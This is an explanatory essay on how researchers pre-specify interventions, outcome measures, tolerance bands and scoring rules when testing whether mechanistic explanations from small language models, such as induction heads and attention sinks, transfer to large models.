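# Specifying in Advance What Effect an Intervention Should Have on a Large Model

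## Testing a small-model explanation on a large model

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted on text. No programmer wrote the rules it follows, so researchers have to run experiments to find out why it behaves as it does, and they run many of them on small models of the same design. If an explanation holds up on small models, researchers can then run a transfer test, in which they make a change to a large model that should have a given effect if the explanation is right, and check for that effect. An advance specification is a document, written before the large-model run, that records what they will change and measure, how large an effect they expect and how they will score each possible result.

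### Why researchers start small

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A training run starts from random parameters and ends with a finished model. At each step, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in some stretches of text. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The optimizer, a rule for updating the parameters, then changes them to lower the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved partway through the run. The random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the training text, so runs that differ only in their seeds produce somewhat different models.

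The most obvious reason to experiment on small models is that they take less compute. The compute a run needs grows with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so increasing both tenfold takes about a hundred times the compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

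Researchers can train a small model many times with different random seeds to see how much of a result is due to chance, but they usually can't afford to do this with larger models. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a widely used public suite of models, estimated that training with 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars, and the suite was released with one run per size. *PolyPythias* (2025) later added nine runs for each of the smaller sizes. The variation among small models is also not a safe estimate of the variation among large ones. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models trained from different seeds diverge early in training, and that only the larger ones later become more similar again.

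Access to a model's training record also matters. Public model suites with saved checkpoints and open training data let researchers follow a behaviour as it forms, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) surveys this work. Companies seldom release that much about their largest models, and even inside a company, larger models have fewer saved checkpoints. In a study at the AI company Anthropic, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) had 200 checkpoints for each small model and 14 or 15 for each full-scale one.

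Interventions, meaning deliberate changes to a model or its training, come in four main kinds:

- Editing the training data. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short snippets of random tokens, each followed by its own copy, into ordinary text to encourage copying.
- Changing the optimizer or the architecture, which is the layout of the network's parts.
- Removing a component from a finished model, often by replacing its output with its average output.
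- Adding a vector to the activations, the numbers that a model computes while it processes a particular text. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, took the average difference in activations between answers that show a behaviour and answers that show its opposite, and added a multiple of it: *x′* = *x* + *αv*. Here *α* is the dose, the strength of the intervention.

Changing the training data, optimizer or architecture requires a new training run for each strength of the intervention. Removing a component or adding a vector works on an existing model, so these are the interventions most outsiders can afford to test on large models.

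A small model is still not a faithful copy of a large one. *the pea the mouse and the llm*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares small models to laboratory mice, which allow controlled intervention, though many treatments that work in mice fail in people. Small models can also mislead when researchers try too few training configurations. Lourie and colleagues tried to recover the regular relation between model size and loss from models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The relation did not appear with 4 configurations per size, but they got an accurate curve with 256. Trends can also reverse as models grow. Sabry and Belz's snippets made copying components appear in earlier layers at 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, but at 1 billion the model trained on ordinary text alone formed them first.

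### What a transfer test adds to a resemblance

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that most studies that trace a behaviour to particular components look at a single model, often at a single checkpoint. Usually nobody knows whether the finding holds in the next larger model. The easy way to find out is to look for the same signs in a larger model. Induction heads show how much this check can establish.

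An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads produce most in-context learning, in which text earlier in the prompt improves a model's predictions. When they removed heads from small models with only attention layers, they found that almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

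"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no experiments that removed induction heads from its full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. For those models, it shows training curves that resemble the small models' curves, with in-context learning improving suddenly early in training, just as induction heads formed, and by about the same amount. The paper's table of evidence lists the support for the claim that these heads account for most in-context learning as causal for small models and correlational for large ones. The paper warns that other mechanisms might form at the same moment and, in models above some size, account for more of the improvement.

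Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed attention heads from 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured few-shot accuracy as the share of correct answers when the prompt contains ten worked examples. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. But some of those induction heads also ranked high in another role, carrying a compact summary of the task. When Yin and Steinhardt spared these, removing the remaining induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Training curves could not have revealed this, because two models can show the same signs even when something different produces them in each. Researchers have to change the suspected cause to find out whether the models work in the same way.

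### A 40% cut and a 9% cut

Running the intervention is not enough, however, if the researchers decide afterwards what its result means. Suppose a small model agrees with 5,000 of 10,000 false statements that users put to it. A researcher traces this to a group of attention heads, and removing them lowers the count to 3,000, a drop of 40%. The large model also starts at 5,000. The researcher finds the corresponding heads by the same procedure, and removing them lowers the count to 4,550, a drop of 9%. With 10,000 statements, that drop is about six standard errors, too large to be explained by sampling error.

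The 9% effect in the large model can be interpreted in two ways. One is that the mechanism is present but diluted, because a large model has more heads and more ways of doing the same thing, so removing one group has less effect. The other is that the explanation has failed to transfer, because the mechanism explains a good part of the behaviour in the small model and hardly any in the large one. Both sound plausible and fit every number, but the dilution interpretation would also have fitted an effect of 25% or 3%. Ten more runs at 9% would confirm the size of the effect without showing which interpretation is right.

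The researcher has no forecast to compare with the 9%. If the explanation implies that these heads do the same share of the work at every model size, the forecast would be 40%, and the result missed it by 31 points. If it implies that the large model spreads the same work evenly over four such groups, of which the researcher removed one, the forecast would be 10%, and 9% is very close. A researcher who didn't choose between these versions before the run can pick the one that fits the result.

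### Three routes by which a partial effect passes as success

A partial effect is a real change in the predicted direction that is smaller than predicted or appears in only some of the predicted outcome measures. Researchers can wrongly count it as a success if they didn't state the expected size beforehand, chose the measure after the experiment, or mistook general damage to the model for the specific effect.

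The prediction was only that the behaviour would fall, so a fall of any size, including 9%, satisfies it. This is a weak test, because a coin toss would predict the direction correctly half the time. The effect may also have shrunk for reasons other than dilution. Researchers tend to follow up strikingly large results, which are large partly by luck, so the effect is often smaller when they repeat the experiment. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes a large 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies and found effects about half the original size.

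Researchers can limit in advance what they will conclude from a test. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) found across the Pythia models that a direction in the activations that reveals an answer can rarely be used to control the output. A repeat on another model family, OLMo-2, gave the same pattern at reduced size. Xun had set a rule beforehand that the verdict could be no stronger than "weak" if the repeat covered fewer than three model sizes, and reported a verdict of "weak".

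The choice of measure gives researchers even more freedom in what they conclude. Yin and Steinhardt also scored their removals with Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between an early and a late token. On that measure, in models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than the task-summary heads, the reverse of the result for few-shot accuracy. Anyone who chose the measure after seeing both results could have reached either conclusion. Tracking many measures can also suggest an effect where none exists. If a researcher tracks 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Vaccaro ran a single experiment, on whether an irrelevant number sways a language model's estimates, under 2,430 defensible specifications, and the results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

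"Hypothesizing after results are known" means fitting a hypothesis to a result and then reporting it as if it had come first. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) stresses that this can happen without intent, for instance through hindsight. A public record does not prevent it by itself. According to *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, 104 of 212 trials with a main outcome in both the registry and the report had changed it in between, though the registry made the changes visible.

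General damage is the hardest of the three to spot, because it can move the outcome measure in the right direction. Suppose that removing the heads makes the large model produce unusable text in reply to 9% of all statements, regardless of their content. Agreement then falls from 5,000 to 4,550, which matches the observed result, but not for the reason the explanation gives. In a real case, Olsson and colleagues found that removing most heads other than the induction heads *raised* their in-context learning score, apparently because the damaged model predicted worse in general, so context could improve its predictions more.

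Interventions can also damage a model at the strengths people intend to use. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method for making a 70-billion-parameter model more honest by changing its activations lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 16 points at the method's working strength. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found side effects to be widespread across 67 behaviours, and says researchers usually check for them only after the intervention, on a few hand-picked measures. Removing random components as a comparison helps show how much of an effect is specific to the chosen ones. In Sabry and Belz's 1-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text, removing the top induction heads cut the score on simple in-context tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for removing the same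 number of random heads.

The advance specification has a remedy for each route. A quantitative prediction for each dose and model size supplies the missing effect size. It comes with a tolerance band (the range around the predicted value that still counts as predicted), and a scoring rule set before the run determines how a 9% cut would count. Naming the outcome measure and how to compute it, in a preregistration whose date others can check, stops the researchers from choosing the measure afterwards, or at least exposes them if they do. The specification also needs a side-effect budget to rule out general damage. This is the largest loss elsewhere that the test may incur and still count as a success. Matched controls are needed for the same purpose. These are interventions that are just as large or disruptive but lack the feature that matters according to the explanation, so they must not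 produce the effect. All of these remedies depend on validity checks, because if the measuring instrument does not work on the large model, the result is neither a pass nor a failure.

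## Stating what will be changed and what will be measured

An explanation drawn from small models is usually general, such as "these heads make the model agree with the user". A transfer test needs a claim about one particular large model. To get from one to the other, researchers have to take four steps:

1. Name the causal feature, the property that produces the behaviour according to the explanation. For the model that agrees with false statements, this might be a signal about the user's opinion that the heads pass on. The heads' positions in the small model are not part of it.
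2. Find a change to the large model that alters the same feature.
3. Name one primary outcome measure, the quantity that decides the test, and write down exactly how to compute it. Researchers can add an internal measure, which they read from the model's activations to check that the intervention reached the causal feature. They should also settle beforehand what they will conclude if the two disagree.
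4. State the conditions under which the explanation makes no prediction. If the large model hardly ever agrees with false statements, for instance, removing the heads is not a useful test, because there is little agreement to reduce.

### Matching a change in one model to a change in another

The second step is the hardest. Suppose the explanation has a single variable *s*, the strength of the signal about the user's opinion, with *s* = 1 in an unmodified model. The model agrees with 3,000 + 2,000*s* out of 10,000 false statements. Removing the group of heads from the small model sets *s* to 0, so it agrees with 3,000.

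Researchers can now forecast the effect on the large model in two ways. They can interpret and then intervene, by reading *s* = 1 from the large model and setting *s* to 0 in the explanation, which gives 3,000. Or they can intervene and then interpret, by removing the corresponding heads from the large model and reading *s* afterwards. If the large model spreads the signal evenly over four groups of heads and they remove one, they will read *s* = 0.75, which gives 4,500. The two forecasts disagree because the large model's equivalent of removing the only group is removing all four groups, not one.

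In symbols, *τ*(*I*(*M*)) should equal *J*(*τ*(*M*)), where *M* is the large model, *τ* is the procedure for reading the explanation's variables from it, *I* is the change to the model and *J* is the matching change to the explanation. Researchers can check this equality without looking at the outcome measure if they have a separate way to read *s*.

If the small network is part of the large one, each of its components has an obvious counterpart, though that counterpart can still be the wrong one. Separately trained models share no components, so researchers have to match heads by what they do, for example by their scores on a copying test. To change the training procedure, researchers can edit the same line of code for both models, but one edit can alter several features at once, as research on attention sinks shows.

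### Attention sinks in a toy task

For each token, an attention head computes a score *z* for that token and every earlier one. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by dividing each *e*^*z* by the sum of all the *e*^*z*. The head's output is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors, which hold the information the head can pass on. The model adds this output to the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads and adds to.

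Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, often a marker for the start of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an attention sink as a token that gets a great deal of attention but carries little information. Such a token also tends to have an unusually small value vector (a value-state drain) and an unusually large vector in the residual stream (a residual-state peak). Most of the residual-stream vector's size comes from a few enormous entries, known as massive activations.

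*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) reproduced all this in models with one to three layers, trained on an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy that uses 64 characters. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. But after a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character copies the one before that trigger, so "at" is followed by "a".

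In the one-layer model, the attention head made the copying predictions and the feed-forward layer made the others. Zeroing the head's output made the copying predictions worse than random guesses and left the others unaffected. The head is therefore useful after a trigger and should add nothing elsewhere. Softmax prevents the head from giving every token zero weight, but the head can add almost nothing by putting its weight on the start marker, whose value vector is close to zero.

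Guo and colleagues argue that the sink and the small value vector reinforce each other during training. When the marker's value vector is small, attending to the marker does little harm to the predictions, so training raises the marker's score. Once most of the attention goes to the marker, any nonzero value vector there disturbs the predictions, so training shrinks the vector further. In a simplified version of the model with a fixed value vector, the marker's score advantage *α* grows at a rate proportional to *e*^(−2*α*). Solving this gives *α* ≈ ½ log *t*, where *t* is training time, so a tenfold increase in *t* adds about 1.15 to the advantage.

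The paper rates four such properties as consistent or inconclusive:

| Property | Theory of the toy task | Toy experiments | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marker's score advantage grows logarithmically | consistent | consistent | inconclusive |
| Its value vector shrinks steadily | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Its residual vector grows linearly | inconclusive | consistent | consistent |
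| Other tokens all give it nearly the same score | consistent | consistent | consistent |

Guo and colleagues then replaced softmax in the toy models with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. All three oddities disappeared. They also replaced Adam, the usual optimizer, which scales each parameter's update by its past gradients, with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). This removed the residual-state peak, but the attention sink remained.

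They did not make either change to a large model. Their evidence on how sinks form in large models comes from saved checkpoints of OLMo-7B, where they measured one layer, mostly on a single short prompt about summer and winter. This evidence is only correlational, like the training curves for induction heads. They did intervene in another model, Llama 2-7B, where zeroing one head's output raised the loss sharply on computer code but hardly changed it on Wikipedia text. This result supports the idea that a head can be active in one context and dormant in another, but it does not test what causes sinks.

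### Testing the ReLU and SGD predictions in larger models

Replacing softmax with ReLU allows attention weights to be exactly zero and no longer requires them to add up to 1. Either change could be the cause, and the toy experiment does not separate them.

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, compared softmax with two alternatives in short training runs at 340 million parameters. They measured the sink rate, the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold, here 0.2. Softmax had a sink rate of 48%. A version that allowed zero weights but still made the weights add up to 1 had a sink rate of 33%, and its largest activations were no smaller than with softmax. Softpick, which also drops the requirement that weights add up to 1, had a sink rate of 0.02%. That requirement is therefore the better candidate for the cause of the sinks, and "replace softmax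 with ReLU" is too vague a description of the intervention because it doesn't say whether the weights must still add up to 1. In full training runs, softpick had a sink rate of zero at both 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters, but the larger model predicted text noticeably worse than its softmax counterpart.

The same experiments show why the outcome measure needs an exact definition. With a threshold of 0.2, the sink rate of the fully trained softmax models fell from 68% at 340 million parameters to 42% at 1.8 billion. With a threshold of 0.3, it fell from 63% to 15%. A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing the results could report that the sink rate fell by 39% or by 76%. The first token's average share of attention needs no threshold, which is one advantage of continuous measures over all-or-nothing ones.

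*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest test of the SGD prediction on real text. In a model with 130 million parameters, changing from Adam to SGD without momentum lowered the largest activation from 432 to 13. But every SGD run also used a modified softmax, with an extra 1 in the denominator, which lets the attention weights add up to less than 1. This modification had already removed nearly all the sinks. The runs could therefore show that SGD removes the large activations, but they could not test the other half of the toy result, that sinks survive SGD. The optimizer was also not the only change, because SGD needed eight times as many training steps.

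*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a larger case. Park and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, replacing Adam with an optimizer chosen to avoid outliers, and the usual outliers did not appear. This result supports the view that the optimizer matters, but it does not test SGD.

Even "large activations" needs a definition that specifies which tokens are measured. When Kaul and colleagues changed only the softmax, the first token's largest activation, averaged across layers, fell from 7,018 to 1,134, while that of the other tokens fell only from 1,015 to 968. The claim about a residual-state peak in the toy task concerns the start marker, so a measure that pools all tokens would not test it.

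### Gating separates the two outcomes

Other researchers tried a different intervention. A gate multiplies a vector by numbers, usually between 0 and 1, that the model computes as it runs. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added gates at several points in a model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are in use for any one token. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), the interventions were changes to the architecture and training of 7-billion-parameter models, each trained from scratch. The two papers use different measures, so their figures are comparable only within each paper:

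| Study | Change | Largest activation | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | None | 1,053 | 46.7% of attention |
| | Gate on the value vectors | 125 | 29.7% of attention |
| | Gate on the heads' outputs | 94 | 4.8% of attention |
| Sun and colleagues | None | 3,818 | 46.0% of heads |
| | Extra rescaling of each block's output | 520 | 44.7% of heads |
| | Training only on predictions with long contexts | 38,470 | 13.0% of heads |

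Qiu and colleagues found that gating the value vectors cut massive activations by 88% while attention sinks persisted, and they conclude that sinks do not require massive activations. They also write that this gate does not reduce attention to the first token, although that attention fell by more than a third in their own measurements. Without a criterion set beforehand, readers can describe this result as either persistence or partial removal of the sinks.

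Sun and colleagues got clearer results. Rescaling the outputs removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks almost unchanged. Training only on long contexts made sinks much rarer, while the largest activation grew tenfold. The models in all three rows predicted text about equally well, so general damage probably doesn't explain the difference.

A claim that some change "will remove extreme-token phenomena" combines two outcomes, removing the extreme activations and removing the attention sinks. After value gating, supporters could cite the activations as evidence for the claim, while critics could cite the sinks as evidence against it. The claim has to be split in two, each with its own primary outcome measure. There was already reason to do this after the toy experiments, where SGD removed the activation peak but left the sink.

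Gating also does not directly test the toy model's ReLU prediction, because the gated models kept softmax. The prediction may still be right even if sinks persist under a gate. If sinks vanish, the explanation gains some support, but other explanations might have led to the same forecast. Researchers have to work out what the explanation implies for gates before they can use gating to test it.

One way is to try the gate on the toy task, as *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers* (2025) did with Bigram-Backcopy. The paper reports that its gate broke the cycle of reinforcement and kept the start marker's value vector at a normal size. That gate differs from the value gate in the 15-billion-parameter model, so the result may not apply to that model.

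Another way is to reason from the causal feature. According to the explanation, a head must output almost nothing at some tokens while still being able to pass on the same earlier information at others. A gate on the head's output allows this because it has a separate setting at each later token. A gate on a value vector does not, because its setting for an earlier token stays the same for every later token that attends to it. The explanation therefore implies that output gates will remove sinks and value gates will largely leave them in place.

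This reasoning fits the 2025 results, but the fit is weak evidence if the reasoning came after them. It would have been a forecast if stated before the 2026 experiments. Separate output gates for each head that depended on the current context lowered the share of sink heads in those experiments from 46.0% to 6.4%. Gates that depended only on a token's position left it at 41.1%.

### When softmax attention needs a sink

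In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that softmax attention needs a sink for one kind of task. At a trigger token, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start marker, and it must output zero everywhere else. In a one-layer softmax model, the attention that non-trigger tokens give to the start marker must approach 100% as the worst-case error approaches zero.

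The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a non-trigger token gives noticeable attention to ordinary tokens. Its output has to be close to zero, so the model must shrink those tokens' value vectors to nearly zero. But then the trigger can't average the information those vectors should carry. Only the start marker can have a near-zero value vector without losing information, because it carries no content. ReLU attention avoids the problem by giving every token a weight of zero, and Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU model that solves the task perfectly with no sink.

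The argument extends to any attention mechanism in which the weights always add up to at least some positive constant and adding a token never increases another token's weight. These conditions specify the causal feature more precisely than "softmax" does. They also help with the fourth step, because the theorem gives no prediction for attention that doesn't meet them or for tasks that never require a head to stay inactive.

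The theorem is much weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more positions. It does not predict what share of heads will be sinks, so the fall to 13% after long-context training does not contradict it. The theorem also does not cover the size of activations, and Ran-Milo's experiments used sequences of only 16 tokens.

Together, the toy experiments and the theorem support a claim that researchers could test on a large language model. They would train two versions that differ only in whether attention uses softmax or ReLU without normalization, with the same optimizer, data and number of steps. The primary outcome measure would be the share of each token's total attention that goes to the first token, averaged over all heads and a fixed set of texts, with the share counted as zero where a head gives no attention. The claim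 is that this share will be lower in the ReLU version. The internal measure would be the length of the first token's value vector relative to those of other tokens, which should no longer be unusually small. These predictions would not apply if the softmax version had no sinks, if the ReLU version failed to learn, or if both versions had gates that could also shut off a head's output. Researchers would need a separate claim about massive activations.

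## Predicting a direction or predicting a number

The claim about ReLU attention is only a directional prediction, so a fall of any size would satisfy it. Researchers can commit themselves to more than that. Take again the large model that agrees with 5,000 of 10,000 false statements. Suppose the explanation now implies that two groups of heads share the work equally, and that removing both would lower agreement by 40%. The researcher could make any of these predictions:

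| Grade | Example | Results that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Removing one group lowers agreement | No change, or a rise |
| Ordering | Halving one group's output lowers agreement least, removing that group lowers it more, and removing both groups lowers it most | Any other order |
| Range | Removing one group lowers agreement by 10% to 30% | Any smaller or larger drop |
| Point value | Removing one group lowers agreement by 20%, give or take 2 points | Any drop outside 18% to 22% |
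| Whole curve | The three interventions lower agreement by 10%, 20% and 40%, each give or take 2 points | A miss on any of the three |

In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, the psychologist Meehl (1978) explained the grades with an imaginary theory of the weather. Nobody would be impressed if the theory predicted rain at some time in April, or more rain in April than in May. If it correctly predicted that 7 of April's 30 days would be rainy, people might still attribute that to luck. Naming the right seven days would be harder to attribute to luck, since there are about two million ways to choose 7 days out of 30. Correctly predicting the rainfall in inches on each of those days would be even more impressive.

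Meehl advised researchers who cannot derive a point value to predict a range, an ordering or the shape of a curve. Predicting a shape can rule out many possible results, even without a number. Early quantum physicists knew from Wien's law that radiation measurements taken at different temperatures should all fall on one curve if plotted in the right way. They did, although the theory could not yet give a formula for the curve.

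### How a false theory passes a directional test

Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, imagined two urns, one of theories and one of experiments. A researcher draws one of each at random and arbitrarily declares that the theory predicts a higher score in the experimental group. Two groups that get different treatment will nearly always differ at least slightly, so a precise enough experiment will find a difference. Half the time it will be in the predicted direction, so a theory with no merit passes about half of its tests.

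Real experiments miss some differences, which lowers the figure a little. *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) works through a typical case with 37 people in each group and an average correlation of 0.30 between unrelated traits. The study would detect a difference 64% of the time, and half of those differences would be in the predicted direction. A worthless theory would therefore have about one chance in three of appearing to be confirmed, rather than the one in twenty that people might expect from the usual significance threshold.

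The argument depends on the premise that nearly everything has some effect on nearly everything else. Meehl's evidence came from surveys. Among 45 facts about some 55,000 Minnesota school pupils, 91% of the pairs were significantly related. He admitted in 1967 that the premise is less convincing for true experiments, where the researcher assigns treatments at random, though he thought it still held. In 1990 he applied it only to correlational research. This limit matters for interventions on a model because they are true experiments. But removing attention heads changes the numbers every later layer works with, so it would be surprising if the outcome measure stayed exactly the same.

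More precise measurement makes a directional test easier to pass. Suppose the researcher tries a million false statements instead of 10,000, and the unmodified model agrees with 500,000. A drop of 2,500, or half a percent, is about 3.5 standard errors, so even this tiny effect confirms the prediction that agreement will fall. A prediction that agreement will fall by exactly 20% becomes harder to pass, because the researcher can now tell 20% from 19%. Meehl called it a paradox that better experiments make tests harder to pass in physics, where theories predict values, but easier in psychology, where they predict directions.

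The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2024) holds that a result is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have exposed the claim as wrong if it were wrong. Mayo (2004) reasons that finding no error is a good sign only if the search would very probably have found any error that existed. A directional test that worthless theories pass 50% of the time is not severe by this standard, however small the statistical error.

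*Heads I win, tails you lose* (Mayo, 2015) includes the solar eclipse of 1919 as one of its examples. Einstein's theory predicted that starlight just grazing the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Newton's theory of gravity, if it applies to light, gives about half that angle. Both theories predict that light bends towards the Sun, so the astronomers had to measure how far it bent to tell the theories apart.

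### A registered number that missed

In August 2026 a researcher registered a point prediction about language models and got the direction right but the number wrong. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, studied groups of 32 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model debating whether a claim is true. Each copy, or agent, reads messages from some of the others and then answers, and the group can settle on the wrong answer. The logic of the test is the same here, although the prediction extrapolated from single agents to groups rather than from small models to large ones.

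Fukushima put 31,824 questions to single agents to measure how strongly each message sways an agent and which way an agent leans before it reads anything. Fukushima then used a mathematical model of the group to calculate, from these measurements, a threshold for *α*, a parameter that is higher when agents read fewer messages. Above *α* = 0.435 ± 0.03, where agents read fewer than about 6.4 of the other 31 on average, a wrong consensus should be impossible from any starting point. Fukushima recorded this prediction in a time-stamped local file on 23 August 2026, before running any group. The test covered groups in which at most 8 of the 32 agents started on the correct side. The share of these groups reaching a wrong consensus should fall below 20% as *α* crosses the threshold.

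The share fell from 98% at *α* = 0.20 to 75% at *α* = 1.00 and stayed far above 20%. Fukushima rejected the prediction after 1,414 debates. If the prediction had been only that groups go wrong less often when their agents read less, it would have passed.

Fukushima then found that the prediction had failed because it used the wrong value for the agents' initial lean. The measured influence of the messages was right. The prediction used the average lean on 17 calibration claims, which was 0.94 towards the correct answer on the paper's scale, but the lean on the four claims in the experiment was only 0.16 to 0.55. With each claim's own lean, the same calculation gave wrong-consensus rates of 93% to 100%, against the 75% to 99% observed. Fukushima made this correction only after seeing the result. Tests on a second model gave better support, since predictions computed only from single-agent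 data matched the type of outcome in 15 of 16 conditions.

Meehl pointed out in 1978 that a prediction never follows from a theory alone. It also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work and that the conditions are as described, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false. Here the false assumption was that a lean measured on one set of claims would carry over to another. Fukushima could identify it because the experiment had measured the lean and the influence of messages separately.

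The tolerance was also too narrow. Other ways of simplifying the same measurements gave thresholds of up to 0.48, outside the band of 0.405 to 0.465. Researchers have to calculate a forecast for the quantity they will measure, but the threshold describes where a group ends up after unlimited debate, and the real debates lasted eight rounds. When Fukushima simulated eight rounds with the original inputs, the share of wrong consensus fell below 20% only at *α* = 0.63. The prediction would therefore have failed even if the inputs had been correct.

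### What a weak explanation can predict

Many explanations of neural networks don't yield a number. Ran-Milo's theorem, for example, doesn't predict what share of heads will be sinks in a large language model. If a reviewer insists on a number, the researcher will have to guess one, and the result will mislead people. Nobody will give up the explanation over a wrong guess, because the number never followed from it, and readers may mistake a lucky guess for a derivation. Meehl recognized this problem in 1967, writing that the state of psychology might be "nobody's fault", since its theories were too undeveloped to give point values and it would be premature to force them to.

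This is a good objection to demanding point values, but a prediction can be more specific than a direction without being a point value. In 1990 Meehl described a theorist who can't say how large a correlation will be but would find anything below 0.35 hard to reconcile with the theory. That is a range prediction, and a correlation of 0.20 would count against it. A researcher who thinks that certain heads produce "much" of a model's agreement can likewise be asked how small the drop would have to be for "much" to be wrong. If no drop would be too small, the explanation doesn't specify how much these heads matter.

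In *Rationality in Psychological Research*, Serlin and Lapsley answered Meehl with a "good-enough principle", under which researchers decide beforehand how close to the prediction is close enough. The width of this tolerance band should reflect what the researchers don't know, including the uncertainty in their inputs and the variation between training runs. A band set this way may be very wide, but predicting a drop between 5% and 60% is still better than predicting a falsely precise 32.5%, because readers can see how little the range rules out.

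### How often the direction carries over anyway

In Meehl's argument, the baseline is a coin toss. A transfer test has a stronger baseline, because someone with no explanation can look at the small models and predict that the large one will behave the same way. Researchers have studied how often this extrapolation gets the direction right, most thoroughly for choices of training data.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 models on 25 text corpora, using 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds. They scored the models on ten multiple-choice tests and compared all 300 pairs of corpora. For about 80% of the pairs, the corpus that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion. They also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several small sizes and extending it to 1 billion parameters.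 For the same amount of compute, none of the eight picked the better corpus more often than ranking the corpora at a single small size did.

The 80% figure is for the average score over all ten tests, and predictability varied widely between individual tests. Rankings on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, were predictable from runs with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute, but rankings on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were hardly predictable from any smaller model.

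The choice of measure for the small models also mattered. Accuracy is all-or-nothing, so a small model gets no credit for raising the probability of a correct answer from 1% to 10% if it still prefers a wrong one. The probability itself is a continuous measure that captures this improvement. When Magnusson and colleagues used it to score the small models on two tests of writing computer code, the share of correctly predicted pairs rose from about chance to 80%. With continuous measures, several well-known tests were more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the compute used at 1 billion parameters. Two mathematics tests benefited only when the researchers also scored the large models by probability. Once the small runs used more than about a tenth of the large run's compute, accuracy tended to predict better. An advance specification should therefore say how the researchers scored the small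 models, because that affects how well plain extrapolation works.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) compared models of 57 million and 760 million parameters, each trained on ten different selections of text. The small models used 175 times less compute, but the selections that gave them a low loss generally gave the large models a low loss too. On two tests this held even though the small models' answers were no better than random guesses. The correlation was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions, especially for models of 40 million parameters.

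A high correlation doesn't mean the effects are equal in size. If every change of training text affected the large models exactly half as much as the small ones, the correlation would still be perfect. Khaddaj and colleagues' results therefore support extrapolating the direction or order of effects more than their size.

The success rate also depends on how researchers train the small models. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 data mixtures using small models and then using larger ones. They tuned the larger models' training settings separately for each mixture. They compared the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. With the usual learning rates, which set how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step, the correlation was below 0.75. With learning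 rates below 0.0001, it was above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model they tried. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.75 means that two mixtures rank in the same order at both model sizes in about 78% of pairs, and a correlation of 0.92 means that they do in about 88%.

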